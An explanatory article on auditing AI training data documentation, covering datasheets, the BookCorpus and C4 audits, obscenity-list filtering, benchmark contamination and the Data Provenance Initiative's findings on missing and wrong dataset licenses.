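# Dataset provenance audits and the accuracy of AI training data documentation

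## Datasheets, documentation debt and how an audit tests a dataset

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a machine learning model learns. These are mostly text for a language model and labeled pictures for an image classifier. Developers copy most of this material from websites, archives and older datasets, and the people who train a model have often never met the people who gathered its data. A provenance audit is an attempt to establish where an existing dataset came from, what it contains and what its licenses allow, and to compare the findings with any documentation.

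Text usually passes from a source site to a dataset, sometimes to a larger collection of datasets, then to a model and finally to an application. Bandy and Vincent (2021) traced one such route in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning*. Authors published their own ebooks on the site Smashwords. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT downloaded thousands of the free ones and released them as BookCorpus, which Google used to train its language model BERT. By 2021, large language models were helping to answer almost every English query on Google. Separately, a programmer gathered a newer set of Smashwords books in 2020, which went into the Pile, a large collection for training language models.

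Information can be lost each time a dataset is passed on. A collector may keep the text of a book but drop its author's name, and whoever bundles the result with twenty other datasets may keep only a title and a file size.

### The datasheet

The best-known remedy is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The final version of their template, from 2021, has fifty questions in seven groups, each ending with a space for other comments.

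| Group | Questions | Example | When the creators deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Who funded the dataset? | No set time |
| Composition | 15 | How many items does it contain? | Read before collecting, answer afterwards |
| Collection process | 11 | Who gathered the data, and for what pay? | Read before collecting, answer afterwards |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | 3 | Did anyone keep the raw data? | Read before processing, answer afterwards |
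| Uses | 5 | For which tasks is it unsuitable? | No set time |
| Distribution | 6 | Which license applies? | Answer before release |
| Maintenance | 7 | Who will look after it? | Answer before release |

The dataset's creators are meant to fill in the datasheet. If they read the questions about consent before they start scraping, they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process because they wanted reflection at least as much as a record. They also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. After feedback from lawyers, they replaced questions about legal compliance with questions of fact, so that nobody filling in the form would have to make a legal judgment. This also helps auditors, because an outsider can check a fact far more easily than an assurance of compliance. But the workflow has no step at which a second person compares the answers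 with the data.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still advises that no training dataset should enter a registry without a datasheet.

Gebru and colleagues tested their questions on datasets they had not made. Their published example covers a set of movie reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee compiled at Cornell University for research on telling favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. They chose it largely because Pang and Lee had documented it so well, yet they still answered six of the fifty questions with "unknown". Those questions ask whether the data includes anything confidential, how it was collected, who collected it and what they were paid, over what period, whether an ethics board reviewed the work, and whether export controls apply. This is a retrospective datasheet, which someone writes after the dataset is already in use, often without having helped create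 it. A poorly documented dataset would probably leave more gaps. Gebru and colleagues accept that even a dataset's creators may be unable to answer every question, and they recommend answering as many as possible.

### Documentation debt

Most datasets were created without a datasheet, which left a backlog of documentation work. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned that developers who rely on ever larger datasets risk "documentation debt", where datasets are "both undocumented and too large to document post hoc". The term was already used for computer code. They recommended budgeting for documentation from the outset and collecting only as much data as that budget covers.

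Bandy and Vincent use "documentation debt" more loosely, for datasets that many people use and few have described. Their examples are BookCorpus and the web corpus C4, for which other researchers had already written retrospective documentation. The looser sense is more useful, because under the strict definition no audit could ever reduce the debt.

Larger datasets are harder to document after they have been built. Among the language models that Bender and colleagues list, training data ranges from 16 gigabytes for BERT in 2019 to 745 gigabytes for Google's T5-11B in 2020. At six bytes per word and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 90 working years to read the smaller dataset and about 4,000 to read the larger one.

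Sampling solves part of the problem of documenting a large corpus. A thousand documents drawn at random give about as good an estimate of the share in English whether the corpus holds a hundred thousand documents or a billion. But a sample can easily miss rare material. If one document in a million contains medical records, a sample of a thousand has roughly one chance in a thousand of including any. A bigger crawl also draws on more sites, each with its own terms of use, so establishing permissions takes more work. Documentation also gets harder with time, as websites close, project pages change and people forget the choices they made.

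A dataset also doesn't have to be enormous to have documentation debt. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to test whether models can sort them by category. The documents date from roughly the 1950s to 2006, and lawyers had them assembled for legal discovery. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), no authoritative statement of what each category contains has ever existed. An auditor could therefore look at a good fraction of the images and still not know what the people who assigned the categories meant by them.

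### Four ways documentation can fail

Suppose a research group releases 60,000 posts from cooking forums, each with a label of "friendly" or "hostile", and writes a datasheet to go with them. (The dataset is invented.)

If the datasheet's license field is blank, a company that wants to train a commercial model does not know whether it may use the dataset. This is a nuisance, but the company can at least see that the information is missing.

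An entry might be wrong, as when the group gives 2019 as the year of collection but hundreds of the posts discuss events of 2022. Gebru and colleagues' own example seems to contain a real error of this kind. It dates the version with 2,000 movie reviews to 2014, but *Movie reviews with polarity from Pang and Lee (2004)*, the help page for the same reviews in quanteda.textmodels, a package for the statistics language R, credits them to a 2004 paper. The error is harmless, but it appears in a document that seven people wrote with unusual care.

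An answer can also be true but too vague to be useful. When asked how it collected the posts, the group writes "from the internet, using software". In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) attribute this weakness to the form, which asks open-ended questions without criteria for judging the answers. They add that authors who submit datasets to conferences may give vague or superficial descriptions, and that reviewers often lack the time or guidance to use them.

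The hardest failure to notice is a statement that is true of the whole dataset but not of some part of it. The group correctly reports that its two labelers agreed on 92% of the posts, but on the 1,500 posts in Portuguese they agreed no more often than chance would predict. The 92% figure would mislead anyone building a Portuguese filter. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes a real case, in which agreement was very low for the Kenyan portion of a dataset with otherwise exemplary documentation.

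### Omission rate and accuracy when answered

Complaints about poor documentation tend to run blanks and errors together. Two fractions keep them apart:

- Omission rate = fields left blank or marked unspecified ÷ all fields that apply.
- Accuracy when answered = filled-in fields that a check finds to be right ÷ filled-in fields checked.

The omission rate for the movie review datasheet is 6 out of 50, or 12%. Excluding three "N/A" answers makes it 6 out of 47, or 13%. Measuring the accuracy of the answers that were given would mean checking them against the reviews and the old project pages, and perhaps asking Pang and Lee what they remember.

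Neither rate predicts the other. Imagine two hosting sites with 1,000 datasets each, and an auditor who checks a single field, the license.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 700 | 50 |
| Filled in and right | 291 | 570 |
| Filled in and wrong | 9 | 380 |
| Omission rate | 70% | 5% |
| Accuracy when answered | 97% | 60% |

A combined score, the share of all datasets that display a correct license, is higher for Site B (57%) than for Site A (29%). But a developer who trusts the displayed licenses would be wrong 3% of the time at Site A and 40% of the time at Site B. Site A could cut its omission rate to zero by making the license field compulsory, but if uploaders then picked any license just to complete the form, the missing licenses would be replaced by incorrect ones.

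Omissions are also easier to measure than accuracy, because an auditor can find them by reading the documentation alone. For *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), two doctoral students scored the public documentation of 16 evaluation resources on six criteria, using a three-level scale whose first two levels are "absent" and "mentioned". Their scores agreed closely. To check accuracy, an auditor also needs the data and an independent way of learning the right answer.

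Some answers are hard to score by the fraction of fields filled in or the fraction of answers that are correct. "From the internet, using software" counts as filled in, and also as correct because it isn't false, so a site full of such answers would score perfectly on both. An auditor who never breaks the data down by language will also accept the 92% agreement figure. Bandy and Vincent answered several questions about BookCorpus with "Likely no", and anyone scoring their datasheet would have to decide beforehand whether that counts as an answer.

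### What an auditor can do

The simplest test is to recount the dataset. An auditor counts the items, removes exact duplicates, counts again, and looks for files that are empty or shorter than the documentation says they should be. The auditor can do this without the creators' cooperation and compare the result with the stated count.

The next step is to search the text. Bandy and Vincent searched BookCorpus for copyright notices and for words on a standard list of obscenities, and they found email addresses in the books they read. A person still has to read the search results, since a listed word may be an insult or a mild oath, and they read a random sample of the matching sentences before describing them. Searches also find only what someone thought to look for, so a search for "all rights reserved" will miss a notice that words the same restriction differently.

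Checking a dataset's license requires research outside its files. The license label on a hosting page may come from whoever uploaded that copy, so the auditor traces the dataset back through each repackaging to the original release and the terms its author chose. The Data Provenance Initiative did this for more than 1,800 datasets.

Auditors can also compare a dataset with an outside reference. Bandy and Vincent collected the Smashwords catalogue to compare the genres in BookCorpus with those on the whole site. A quicker check of the same type, looking at someone else's citation, settled the date of the movie reviews. But references have faults too. A catalogue from 2021 describes the site several years after the original download.

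All of these methods assume that the auditor has the right files, but widely copied datasets exist in several versions. Bandy and Vincent could not confirm that their files were the ones Google used to train BERT, although the files matched many of the published statistics. Other research starts from the finished model and uses statistical tests to judge whether it was trained on a given text. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these tests require a suitable comparison group of texts that the model was not trained on.

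Inspecting a dataset's files cannot answer some datasheet questions, such as why someone assembled the data, who did the work, what they earned, or whether an ethics board approved it. Bandy and Vincent had the BookCorpus files but still entered "Unknown" for who collected the data, for what pay, and over what period. Earlier, Gebru and colleagues could not answer the same questions about the movie review dataset either.

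Consent is a partial exception, because files can contain evidence that it was not given. If a book forbids redistribution on its first page, there is good reason to think that its author did not agree to its inclusion in a public dataset. The absence of such a notice does not prove consent, since the author may never have imagined the use. An auditor needs emails, pay records, ethics approvals or the recollections of the people involved to settle questions about consent and labor. An accuracy figure based only on files therefore covers counts and contents, but provides little information about consent or labor.

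## BookCorpus and C4: two corpora documented after they were in use

Yukun Zhu, Ryan Kiros and their colleagues introduced BookCorpus in 2015, in a paper on matching film dialogue to passages in the corresponding books. They never wrote a datasheet for it, but the paper described it in one paragraph and a table of six statistics. Nearly all of that description concerns counts and contents, which an outsider can check against the files. Bandy and Vincent did this, first in a preprint, *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), and then in a conference paper later that year.

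| Creators' description | Files that Bandy and Vincent obtained |
|---|---|
| 11,038 books | 11,038 book files, but only 7,185 different books |
| 74,004,228 sentences | 74,004,228 |
| 984,846,357 words | 984,846,357 in the sentence files, 811,601,031 in the separate book files |
| Only books of more than 20,000 words | 655 files under 20,000 words, 291 of them under 10,000; 98 empty files |
| 2,865 romance, 1,479 fantasy and 786 science fiction books | 2,880, 1,502 and 823 |
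| Authors "yet unpublished" | Authors who had published their own ebooks on Smashwords |

The dataset came as a folder of separate books for each genre and as two huge files with one sentence per line. The reported sentence and word totals match the sentence files exactly. Zhu, Kiros and colleagues had evidently counted with care, but they reported the number of book files as the number of books.

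Bandy and Vincent found the duplicates by looking for repeated filenames and then using a program to compare the files line by line. The copies were identical for all but five of the repeated titles. They inspected the other five by hand and found slightly different or cut-off versions of the same book.

| Copies of each book | Books | Files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,255 | 4,255 |
| 2 | 2,101 | 4,202 |
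| 3 | 741 | 2,223 |
| 4 | 82 | 328 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 7,185 | 11,038 |

Bandy and Vincent published the first two columns. The third is their product and adds up to exactly the creators' 11,038, so duplicates account for the whole gap. About 35% of the files are surplus copies. The genre folders are the likely cause, because a novel that its author listed as both romance and young adult would appear in both folders. A model trained on every file would be trained on some novels five times as often as others, apparently just because of their genre tags.

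Bandy and Vincent suspect that many of the short files are longer books that lost part of their text. Smashwords lets visitors search for books of over 20,000 words, and Zhu, Kiros and colleagues probably used that option. If so, the description fits the original books but not the shortened files. The separate book files also contain about 173 million fewer words than the sentence files, and the empty and shortened files probably explain only some of the difference.

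These gaps add to the doubt about which version trained BERT. By 2021 the project's website no longer offered the dataset and told visitors to collect their own from Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent got their copy through a security flaw in the site and reported the flaw. They think their copy is either the original or a lightly modified version, and suggest some of the empty files could be books the researchers later removed. The duplicates are unlikely to be a later change, since the original count of 11,038 already includes them.

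### Copyright and genre in BookCorpus

The creators' description does not mention permission or licensing, but some of the books contain notices about them. Bandy and Vincent counted several standard ones in the sentence files. A request that readers who did not buy the book return to Smashwords and purchase a copy occurs 788 times. A ban on redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes" occurs 111 times. A statement that the book is free but still the author's property, and that nobody may copy or distribute it, occurs 109 times.

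It is unclear how many books these notices cover, because the counts may include duplicate books and they miss notices with other wording. Bandy and Vincent put the number of affected books in the hundreds. They conclude from a plain reading of the notices that distributing BookCorpus violated the authors' restrictions, but they leave the legal question to copyright specialists and note that courts have sometimes accepted a fair use defense in related cases.

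BookCorpus is skewed toward romance, but the skew is hard to measure. Romance makes up 26.1% of BookCorpus, compared with 18.0% of its 2020 replacement BookCorpusOpen and 16.0% of the Smashwords catalogue in April 2021. The BookCorpus figure counts a book once for every folder it appears in. The catalogue figure is based on incomplete data, since Bandy and Vincent collected 411,826 titles from a site that reported more than 565,000. They think a default filter hid the adult erotica. They also stress that there is no correct mix of genres and that whether the skew matters depends on how the corpus is used. A romance novel with an adults-only warning on its opening page is harmless to a reader who chose it, but a model trained on it could produce similar text for someone who didn't ask for it.

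### C4's recipe and what it left unsaid

Bandy and Vincent found 537,878 different sentences in BookCorpus with at least one word from the standard list of obscenities. These sentences include slurs and pornographic dialogue. C4's creators used the same list to exclude entire web pages.

C4 is short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google engineers built it to train the language model T5, starting from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages. They published the recipe in detail:

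- Keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark and have at least three words.
- Drop pages with fewer than five sentences, or with the "lorem ipsum" text that designers use as filler.
- Drop pages that a language detector rates as less than 99% likely to be English.
- Where a run of three sentences occurs more than once, keep one copy.
- Drop any page that contains a word on the obscenity list.

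According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, the list has more than 400 words, and engineers at the picture agency Shutterstock compiled it to filter the suggestions in their search box. Choosing search suggestions is a much smaller decision than choosing which pages a language model may learn from.

This recipe did not identify the websites that had supplied the text or the material that the filters had removed, and Google did not offer the finished corpus for download. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI re-created it, as two journalists recount in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. A team from the institute and the University of Washington then audited the re-created corpus. Their paper first appeared as Dodge, Sap and colleagues' *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus* (2021). A longer version, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*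 (2021), followed at a conference that November.

Dodge and colleagues argue that documentation of a web corpus should cover its metadata, the text it includes and the text it excludes. To study the exclusions, they used a version of C4 with every filter applied except the obscenity list. This version has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), while the finished C4 has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The list therefore removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The filter removed any page that contained a listed word, and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

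### Where the text came from

The sources of C4's text would have been hard to guess from the method used to build it. Google's patent site contributes the most tokens, ahead of English Wikipedia. News sites and scientific publishers also rank high, and almost 34 million tokens come from US military sites.

Even the largest source in C4 supplies only a small share of its documents. Dodge and colleagues list the patents by issuing office, and the entries add up to 90,671 documents, or about one in every 4,000. *The Washington Post* originally planned to sort the top 1,000 websites by hand, but Storybench reports that these held only 8% of the tokens. A datasheet would most naturally list the leading sources, and such a list would omit most of C4.

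Dodge and colleagues had to estimate when and where pages were written from indirect evidence. They estimated a page's date from the first time the Internet Archive recorded its address, which put 92% of documents between 2011 and 2019. The archive had only about 60% of the addresses and sometimes records a page months late. They estimated location from where a site is hosted, which put 51.3% of pages in the United States. Pages hosted in India came to 3.4% of the American number, and those hosted in Nigeria to 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent space in foreign data centers, so these figures probably understate how much Indians and Nigerians wrote, though foreign hosting would have to be very common to explain the whole gap.

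### What the text contains

Software produced some of the patent text in C4. Google's patent site machine-translates foreign patents into English, and more than a tenth of the patents in the corpus come from offices that require filings in another language, such as those of Japan, China and South Korea. Dodge and colleagues treat that as an upper limit on the translated share, since some applicants supply their own English version. Software also converted scans of many older patents to text. Some of these were then machine-translated, so errors from the conversion carried over into the translation.

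Dodge and colleagues then looked for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains questions or answers from a test later used to evaluate it, so the model can score well from memory. They searched C4 for exact matches, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. For tests that ask a model to write something, such as a summary, they found between 1.87% and 24.88% of the reference answers.

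Both extremes come from one collection of Reddit posts, which has a version with short summaries (24.88%) and a version with long ones (1.87%). The rate for one-sentence news summaries was 15.49%. Length probably explains much of the difference between the two Reddit versions, because a short summary is more likely to appear word for word somewhere on the web. Exact matching will also miss long answers that appear with a few words changed.

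Matches for the questions alone ranged from 1.8% to 53.6%. These matter less, since a model trained on a question has not necessarily been trained on its answer. Dodge and colleagues also checked whether the crawl had picked up copies of standard classification tests posted with answers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and found none. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's in My Big Data?*, later searched C4 and three other corpora for 82 benchmarks. Only 15 reached 5% contamination in any of the four corpora.

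### What the filters removed

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the obscenity list had removed and sorted them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. The list was more likely to remove pages that mention sexual orientation than pages that mention race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

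Dodge and colleagues also wanted to know whose writing the list removed. They considered it impracticable and unethical to guess each author's race, so they classified the dialect of each document instead. They used a classifier that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had trained in 2016 on 60 million tweets with known locations, using US census data on race and ethnicity. It learned which words are typical of tweets from areas with different populations. The classifier gives each document a probability for each of four categories, and they assigned the document to the most probable one.

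| Dialect category | Removed by the obscenity list | Share of finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The differences are large, but the classifier limits what can be concluded from them. It was trained on tweets, and web pages are longer and usually more formal. A Black lawyer's article on contract law would almost certainly be classified as White-aligned, so the 42% figure describes a style of writing, not Black authors in general. Labeling each document by its highest score also hides uncertainty, because a document scored 40% White-aligned and 35% African American counts entirely as White-aligned.

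The obscenity list and the classifier may also pick up the same words. The list includes a reclaimed slur that, as Dodge and colleagues point out, is less offensive when Black speakers use it. A page of song lyrics could be removed because it contains that word, and classified as African American English partly for the same reason. Such pages would still be missing from the corpus, but the 42% would be a poor guide to how often other writing in the dialect is removed.

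The list is also not the main reason African American English is so rare in C4. The table's figures imply that it would have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus without the list. Either the web crawl contained very little of it, or a classifier trained on tweets fails to recognize most of it on web pages. Even so, Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data at all, and the removal of harmless medical and legal pages supports that recommendation whether or not the classifier is accurate.

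### Copyright and site owners' restrictions in C4

Dodge and colleagues expected C4 to contain personal information and copyrighted text, but left measuring it to others. Elazar and colleagues estimated that C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. They read 100 examples of each and judged 99% of the email addresses and 92% of the phone numbers to be genuine. Unlike in BookCorpus, they found no exact duplicate documents. They did find clusters of pages that software had generated from a template, such as a phone lookup site's pages for each number.

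Storybench reports that *The Washington Post*, in its 2023 analysis of C4, searched for the copyright symbol and got about 200 million hits. This count is of little use for judging whether owners permitted copying, because many websites print the symbol automatically on every page, whatever their owners think about copying, and text without it is usually under copyright too.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, looked for more direct evidence of what site owners want. They checked for restrictions in each site's terms of service and in its robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site that automated crawlers should stay out of. They studied the 2,000 largest sites in each of three corpora, including C4, plus a random sample of smaller ones, and extrapolated to the full corpora.

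By April 2024, sites that supplied about 5% of C4's tokens had used robots.txt to block at least one major AI or archiving crawler completely, up from about 1% in mid-2023. Terms of service that forbid crawling or AI use covered far more of the tokens. The headline figure is about 45%, and the detailed estimate is 43.2%, plus or minus 15.2 points, so the true share could plausibly be from 28% to 58%. The margin is wide because it is difficult to estimate millions of small sites from a sample.

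Both figures describe websites five years after the crawl that produced C4. They are good evidence that many owners now object, but they don't show whether Google ignored anyone's stated wishes in 2019. Longpre and colleagues do not treat the earlier absence of restrictions as consent. Even if a 2019 datasheet had described the permissions accurately, it could mislead a developer who relied on it today.

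### Mistakes in the audits

Both audits contain errors of their own. To estimate how many people wrote BookCorpus, Bandy and Vincent multiplied the number of books in the dataset by the ratio of authors to free books in the 2021 Smashwords catalogue (29,272 to 65,556). They swapped two digits in the number of books, using 7,815 instead of 7,185, and got 3,490 authors instead of about 3,208. The error appears in both the preprint and the conference paper.

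The mistake inflates the estimate by 9%, and readers can spot it because Bandy and Vincent printed the multiplication. It probably matters less than the assumption that the ratio was the same when Zhu, Kiros and colleagues collected the books.

Bandy and Vincent changed another figure between versions. They matched 2,680 of the books to current Smashwords listings to see how many were no longer free. In the preprint, they reported 406 in two places and 438 in a third, with a total price of $1,182.21. In the conference paper, they reported 323 books and $930.18. They now call these books "unique", so the earlier counts may have included duplicates, but the main text does not explain the change.

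Dodge and colleagues write in the introduction to their conference paper that C4 draws on 365 million "domains", meaning websites. But their table gives 365 million as the number of documents, each from a single web address. Longpre and colleagues counted 15,928,138 domains, so the introduction overstates the number of websites by a factor of about 23. Dodge and colleagues also describe the obscenity list in their discussion as "more likely to include minority voices", the opposite of what they found.

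Their removal rates don't quite match their document counts either. Weighting the rates by the size of each dialect category suggests that the list removed about 6.3% of documents, but the drop from 395 million to 365 million is 7.6%. Perhaps the classifier assigned no dialect to some pages. The difference is too small to affect the comparison between dialects.

C4's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models, lists 364,868,892 training documents in the finished corpus. Elazar and colleagues got the same number in their own count. On the same page, the field for why the dataset was created held only a placeholder.

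## The Data Provenance Initiative's audit of dataset licenses

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of lawyers and machine learning researchers, checked the licenses of 1,858 datasets. Its audit was broader but narrower in focus than that of Bandy and Vincent, who checked dozens of facts about a single dataset. The sample is large enough to calculate how often a website omits licenses and how often the ones it lists are correct. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the preprint and includes a full table of counts. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024) is the journal version.

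Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a language model to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The datasets come in 44 collections, which experts chose because they are widely used. Five collections supply 1,711 of the datasets, or 92%. One of the five, CommitPackFT, contains code changes from GitHub and counts as 277 datasets, apparently one for each programming language. If the auditors made a single decision about its license, that decision accounts for 15% of their results.

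### How the auditors decided which license applied

The auditors followed the same steps for each dataset:

1. Gather every license reported for it on GitHub, on Hugging Face, in its paper, on the page of its collection and on Papers with Code, a catalogue that links research papers to their code and data.
2. Look for a license that the authors gave to the data, not just to the accompanying code. A license on GitHub counts only if the authors mention the data in connection with it, and a Hugging Face label counts only if the dataset's creator uploaded it.
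3. Record the type of license, or "unspecified" if there is none for the data.
4. Note whether the license limits use to non-commercial or academic purposes, whether it requires credit, and whether it has a share-alike clause, which requires adaptations to carry the same license. If a dataset has several licenses, apply the strictest.
5. Add the sources of the text and the identity of the creators, for companies that want to make their own judgment of the risk.

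The second step matters most, because Mahari and colleagues think most wrong labels come from mistaking a code license for a data license. A research group might publish its code on GitHub under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, but state further down the page that the dataset is for academic research only. Someone who later copies the dataset to Hugging Face sees the MIT license and enters it as the dataset's license.

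### Missing and wrong licenses on three websites

Each of the three sites listed no license for about 70% of the datasets. The auditors' search reduced the number without a license to 570, or 31%, so most of the gaps were avoidable. Of the 1,289 datasets with no license on Hugging Face, the auditors found licenses elsewhere for 894, and 677 of those allowed commercial use. A missing license is therefore more likely to keep a cautious company from using a dataset that allows commercial use than to hide a restriction.

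Mahari and colleagues did not calculate how often a license label is right when one is given, but this can be calculated from their counts. A label is right if it falls in the same category (commercial, non-commercial or academic-only) as the auditors' own label.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No license displayed | 1,339 | 1,289 | 1,299 |
| License displayed | 519 | 569 | 559 |
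| – same category as the auditors' | 349 | 260 | 478 |
| – different category | 58 | 134 | 34 |
| – auditors found no license for the data | 112 | 175 | 47 |
| Omission rate | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Accuracy when answered | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| Accuracy, leaving out datasets with no license | 86% | 66% | 93% |

The omission rates are nearly identical, but a displayed license was almost twice as likely to be correct on Papers with Code as on Hugging Face. The preprint's abstract reports "error rates of 50%+", but only Hugging Face has an error rate that high when missing licenses are excluded.

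The last row of the table is arguably fairer to the websites, because an author who puts a license on a GitHub repository that also holds the data may well have meant it to cover the data too. The auditors acknowledge that some legal teams would accept such a license. Even so, a third of the remaining Hugging Face labels were wrong.

The riskiest label for a company is one that permits commercial use. Hugging Face displayed 462 such labels. The auditors agreed with 176 (38%), found a restriction in 122 cases (26%) and found no license in the other 164. They agreed with 313 of 351 (89%) on Papers with Code. GitHub displayed no non-commercial or academic licenses, although 432 of the datasets had one, probably because GitHub is built around software and standard open-source licenses do not forbid commercial use.

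Mahari and colleagues' best-known figures combine missing license labels with incorrect ones. The team reports that Hugging Face labels are too permissive for 505 of 1,858 datasets (27%). That total works out only if "unspecified" ranks between commercial and non-commercial licenses in strictness, so that a blank label counts as too permissive whenever the real license is restrictive. Blanks make up 217 of the 505 cases. In another 164, Hugging Face displayed a commercial license but the auditors found no license. The other 124 labels understated a restriction the auditors had found. Blanks make up a larger share of the "too permissive" cases on GitHub (374 of 544) and Papers with Code (256 of 296).

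### Disputes over the auditors' own labels

These accuracy figures hold only if the auditors were right. Mahari and colleagues describe their labels as best efforts to verify what dataset authors reported about themselves, not as legal advice. They also assume that the authors own some copyright in their datasets, which depends on where the material came from and how much the authors added. The test is not fully independent of the websites, because the auditors counted a Hugging Face label as evidence if the creator had uploaded it, which could only have raised Hugging Face's score.

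The audit's most contentious decision was how to classify text written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use the output to develop competing models. These terms are a contract with the customer, not a license, but the auditors treated them as a non-commercial license. They were the second most common "license" in the audit, at 12.3%. Mahari and colleagues classified them this way partly for simplicity and partly because OpenAI clearly does not want its output to help commercial competitors.

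The auditors acknowledge that a developer who downloads a dataset someone else generated with ChatGPT never agreed to OpenAI's terms and may not be bound by them. Publishing such a dataset does not itself compete with OpenAI, though the publisher could foresee that others would use it to compete. OpenAI could act against those users under copyright law only if it owns copyright in its models' output. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) cite an argument by the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley that many restrictions in AI terms of use are more fragile than license conditions.

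This decision could change the results substantially. Hugging Face displayed a commercial license for 113 datasets that the auditors classified as non-commercial, and the table does not show how many of these were classified that way because of OpenAI's terms. If OpenAI's terms were the reason for all 113, and the terms do not bind third parties, Hugging Face's accuracy would rise from 46% to 66%, or from 66% to 95% excluding datasets that had no license. These are upper limits, since some of the 113 probably have an ordinary non-commercial license. Even so, the 46% figure is much less certain than the 69% omission rate.

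The preprint also has some inconsistent figures. In a chart caption, Mahari and colleagues report that 73% of licenses require credit and 33% have a share-alike clause, but in the text they give 85% and 30%. Perhaps one pair is based on licenses and the other on datasets. Their list of collections has 38 entries, not 44, although the datasets in it do add up to 1,858.

The audit also found a rapid change in how researchers license datasets. In most years before 2022, between half and four-fifths of new datasets had no license. In 2023 only 12% lacked one, but 61% were restricted to non-commercial or academic use, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years. Much of the increase came from datasets generated with commercial models, so its size also depends partly on how one interprets OpenAI's terms.

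### Tracing a license back to its sources

Mahari and colleagues used the term "license laundering" for the loss or replacement of a dataset's original license terms when people repackage it. One example is Books3, a collection of pirated books that circulated under an MIT license. A dataset can also keep the license its creator chose but contain material the creator had no right to license that way. Comparing labels on different websites will not reveal this problem, because the labels may all agree.

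The Data Provenance Initiative addressed this in a larger audit of 3,916 text, speech and video datasets. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) recorded each dataset's own license separately from the terms of its sources, such as a website's terms of service or the conditions on a model's output. They therefore no longer had to treat OpenAI's terms as a license. By volume, 21% of the text had a non-commercial license, but 99.8% came from datasets with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. For speech the figures were 26% and 78%, and for video 33% and 99%.

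A developer who could separate the restricted material from the rest would have far more text for commercial use than the 99.8% figure suggests. Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supply about half of the text, and Wikipedia allows commercial use. Most of that text must therefore be in datasets that also include something restricted, such as ChatGPT output.

*Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn et al., 2025) describes a system from LG AI Research that automates the tracing of dataset licenses. The system searches the web for whatever went into a dataset, including other datasets, AI models, software and websites. It collects the license terms of each source, then looks for the sources of those sources, and continues until it finds no more. For each of 18 legal criteria, it gives the dataset the worst score found anywhere in its ancestry.

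They ran it on the 3,000 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face and 612 from the Data Provenance Initiative's collection. Of these datasets, 2,852 allowed commercial use under their own licenses, but only 605 of those (21%) still did once their sources were traced. The longest chain of sources had 16 steps.

To test the system, Kim and colleagues had five legal experts trace 216 datasets and agree on the answers.

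| | System | Lawyer working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the sources | 81% | 64% |
| Agreement on the license terms | 96% | 88% |
| Time per dataset | 53 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Cost per dataset | $0.29 | $207 |

Trained lawyers working alone missed or misidentified about a third of the sources, which shows how hard it is to establish a dataset's provenance. It also suggests that manual audits, including the Data Provenance Initiative's, contain errors that the auditors cannot detect.

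The 21% is best read as a cautious company's estimate. The worst score decides the result, so a single wrongly identified source can disqualify a dataset. The system also found no license terms for more than half of the 17,429 items it traced. It counts restrictions in the terms of AI models, so the dispute about OpenAI affects this result too. Kim and colleagues also report that a dataset appears less risky than its direct source in 62.6% of links, but their counts (8,952 exceptions among 25,266 links) give 64.6%.

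### From datasets to models and applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada traced licenses from datasets to the models trained on them, and then to applications on GitHub that load those models. They found that only 3.9% of share-alike datasets led to a share-alike model. From model to application, 35.5% of transitions replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

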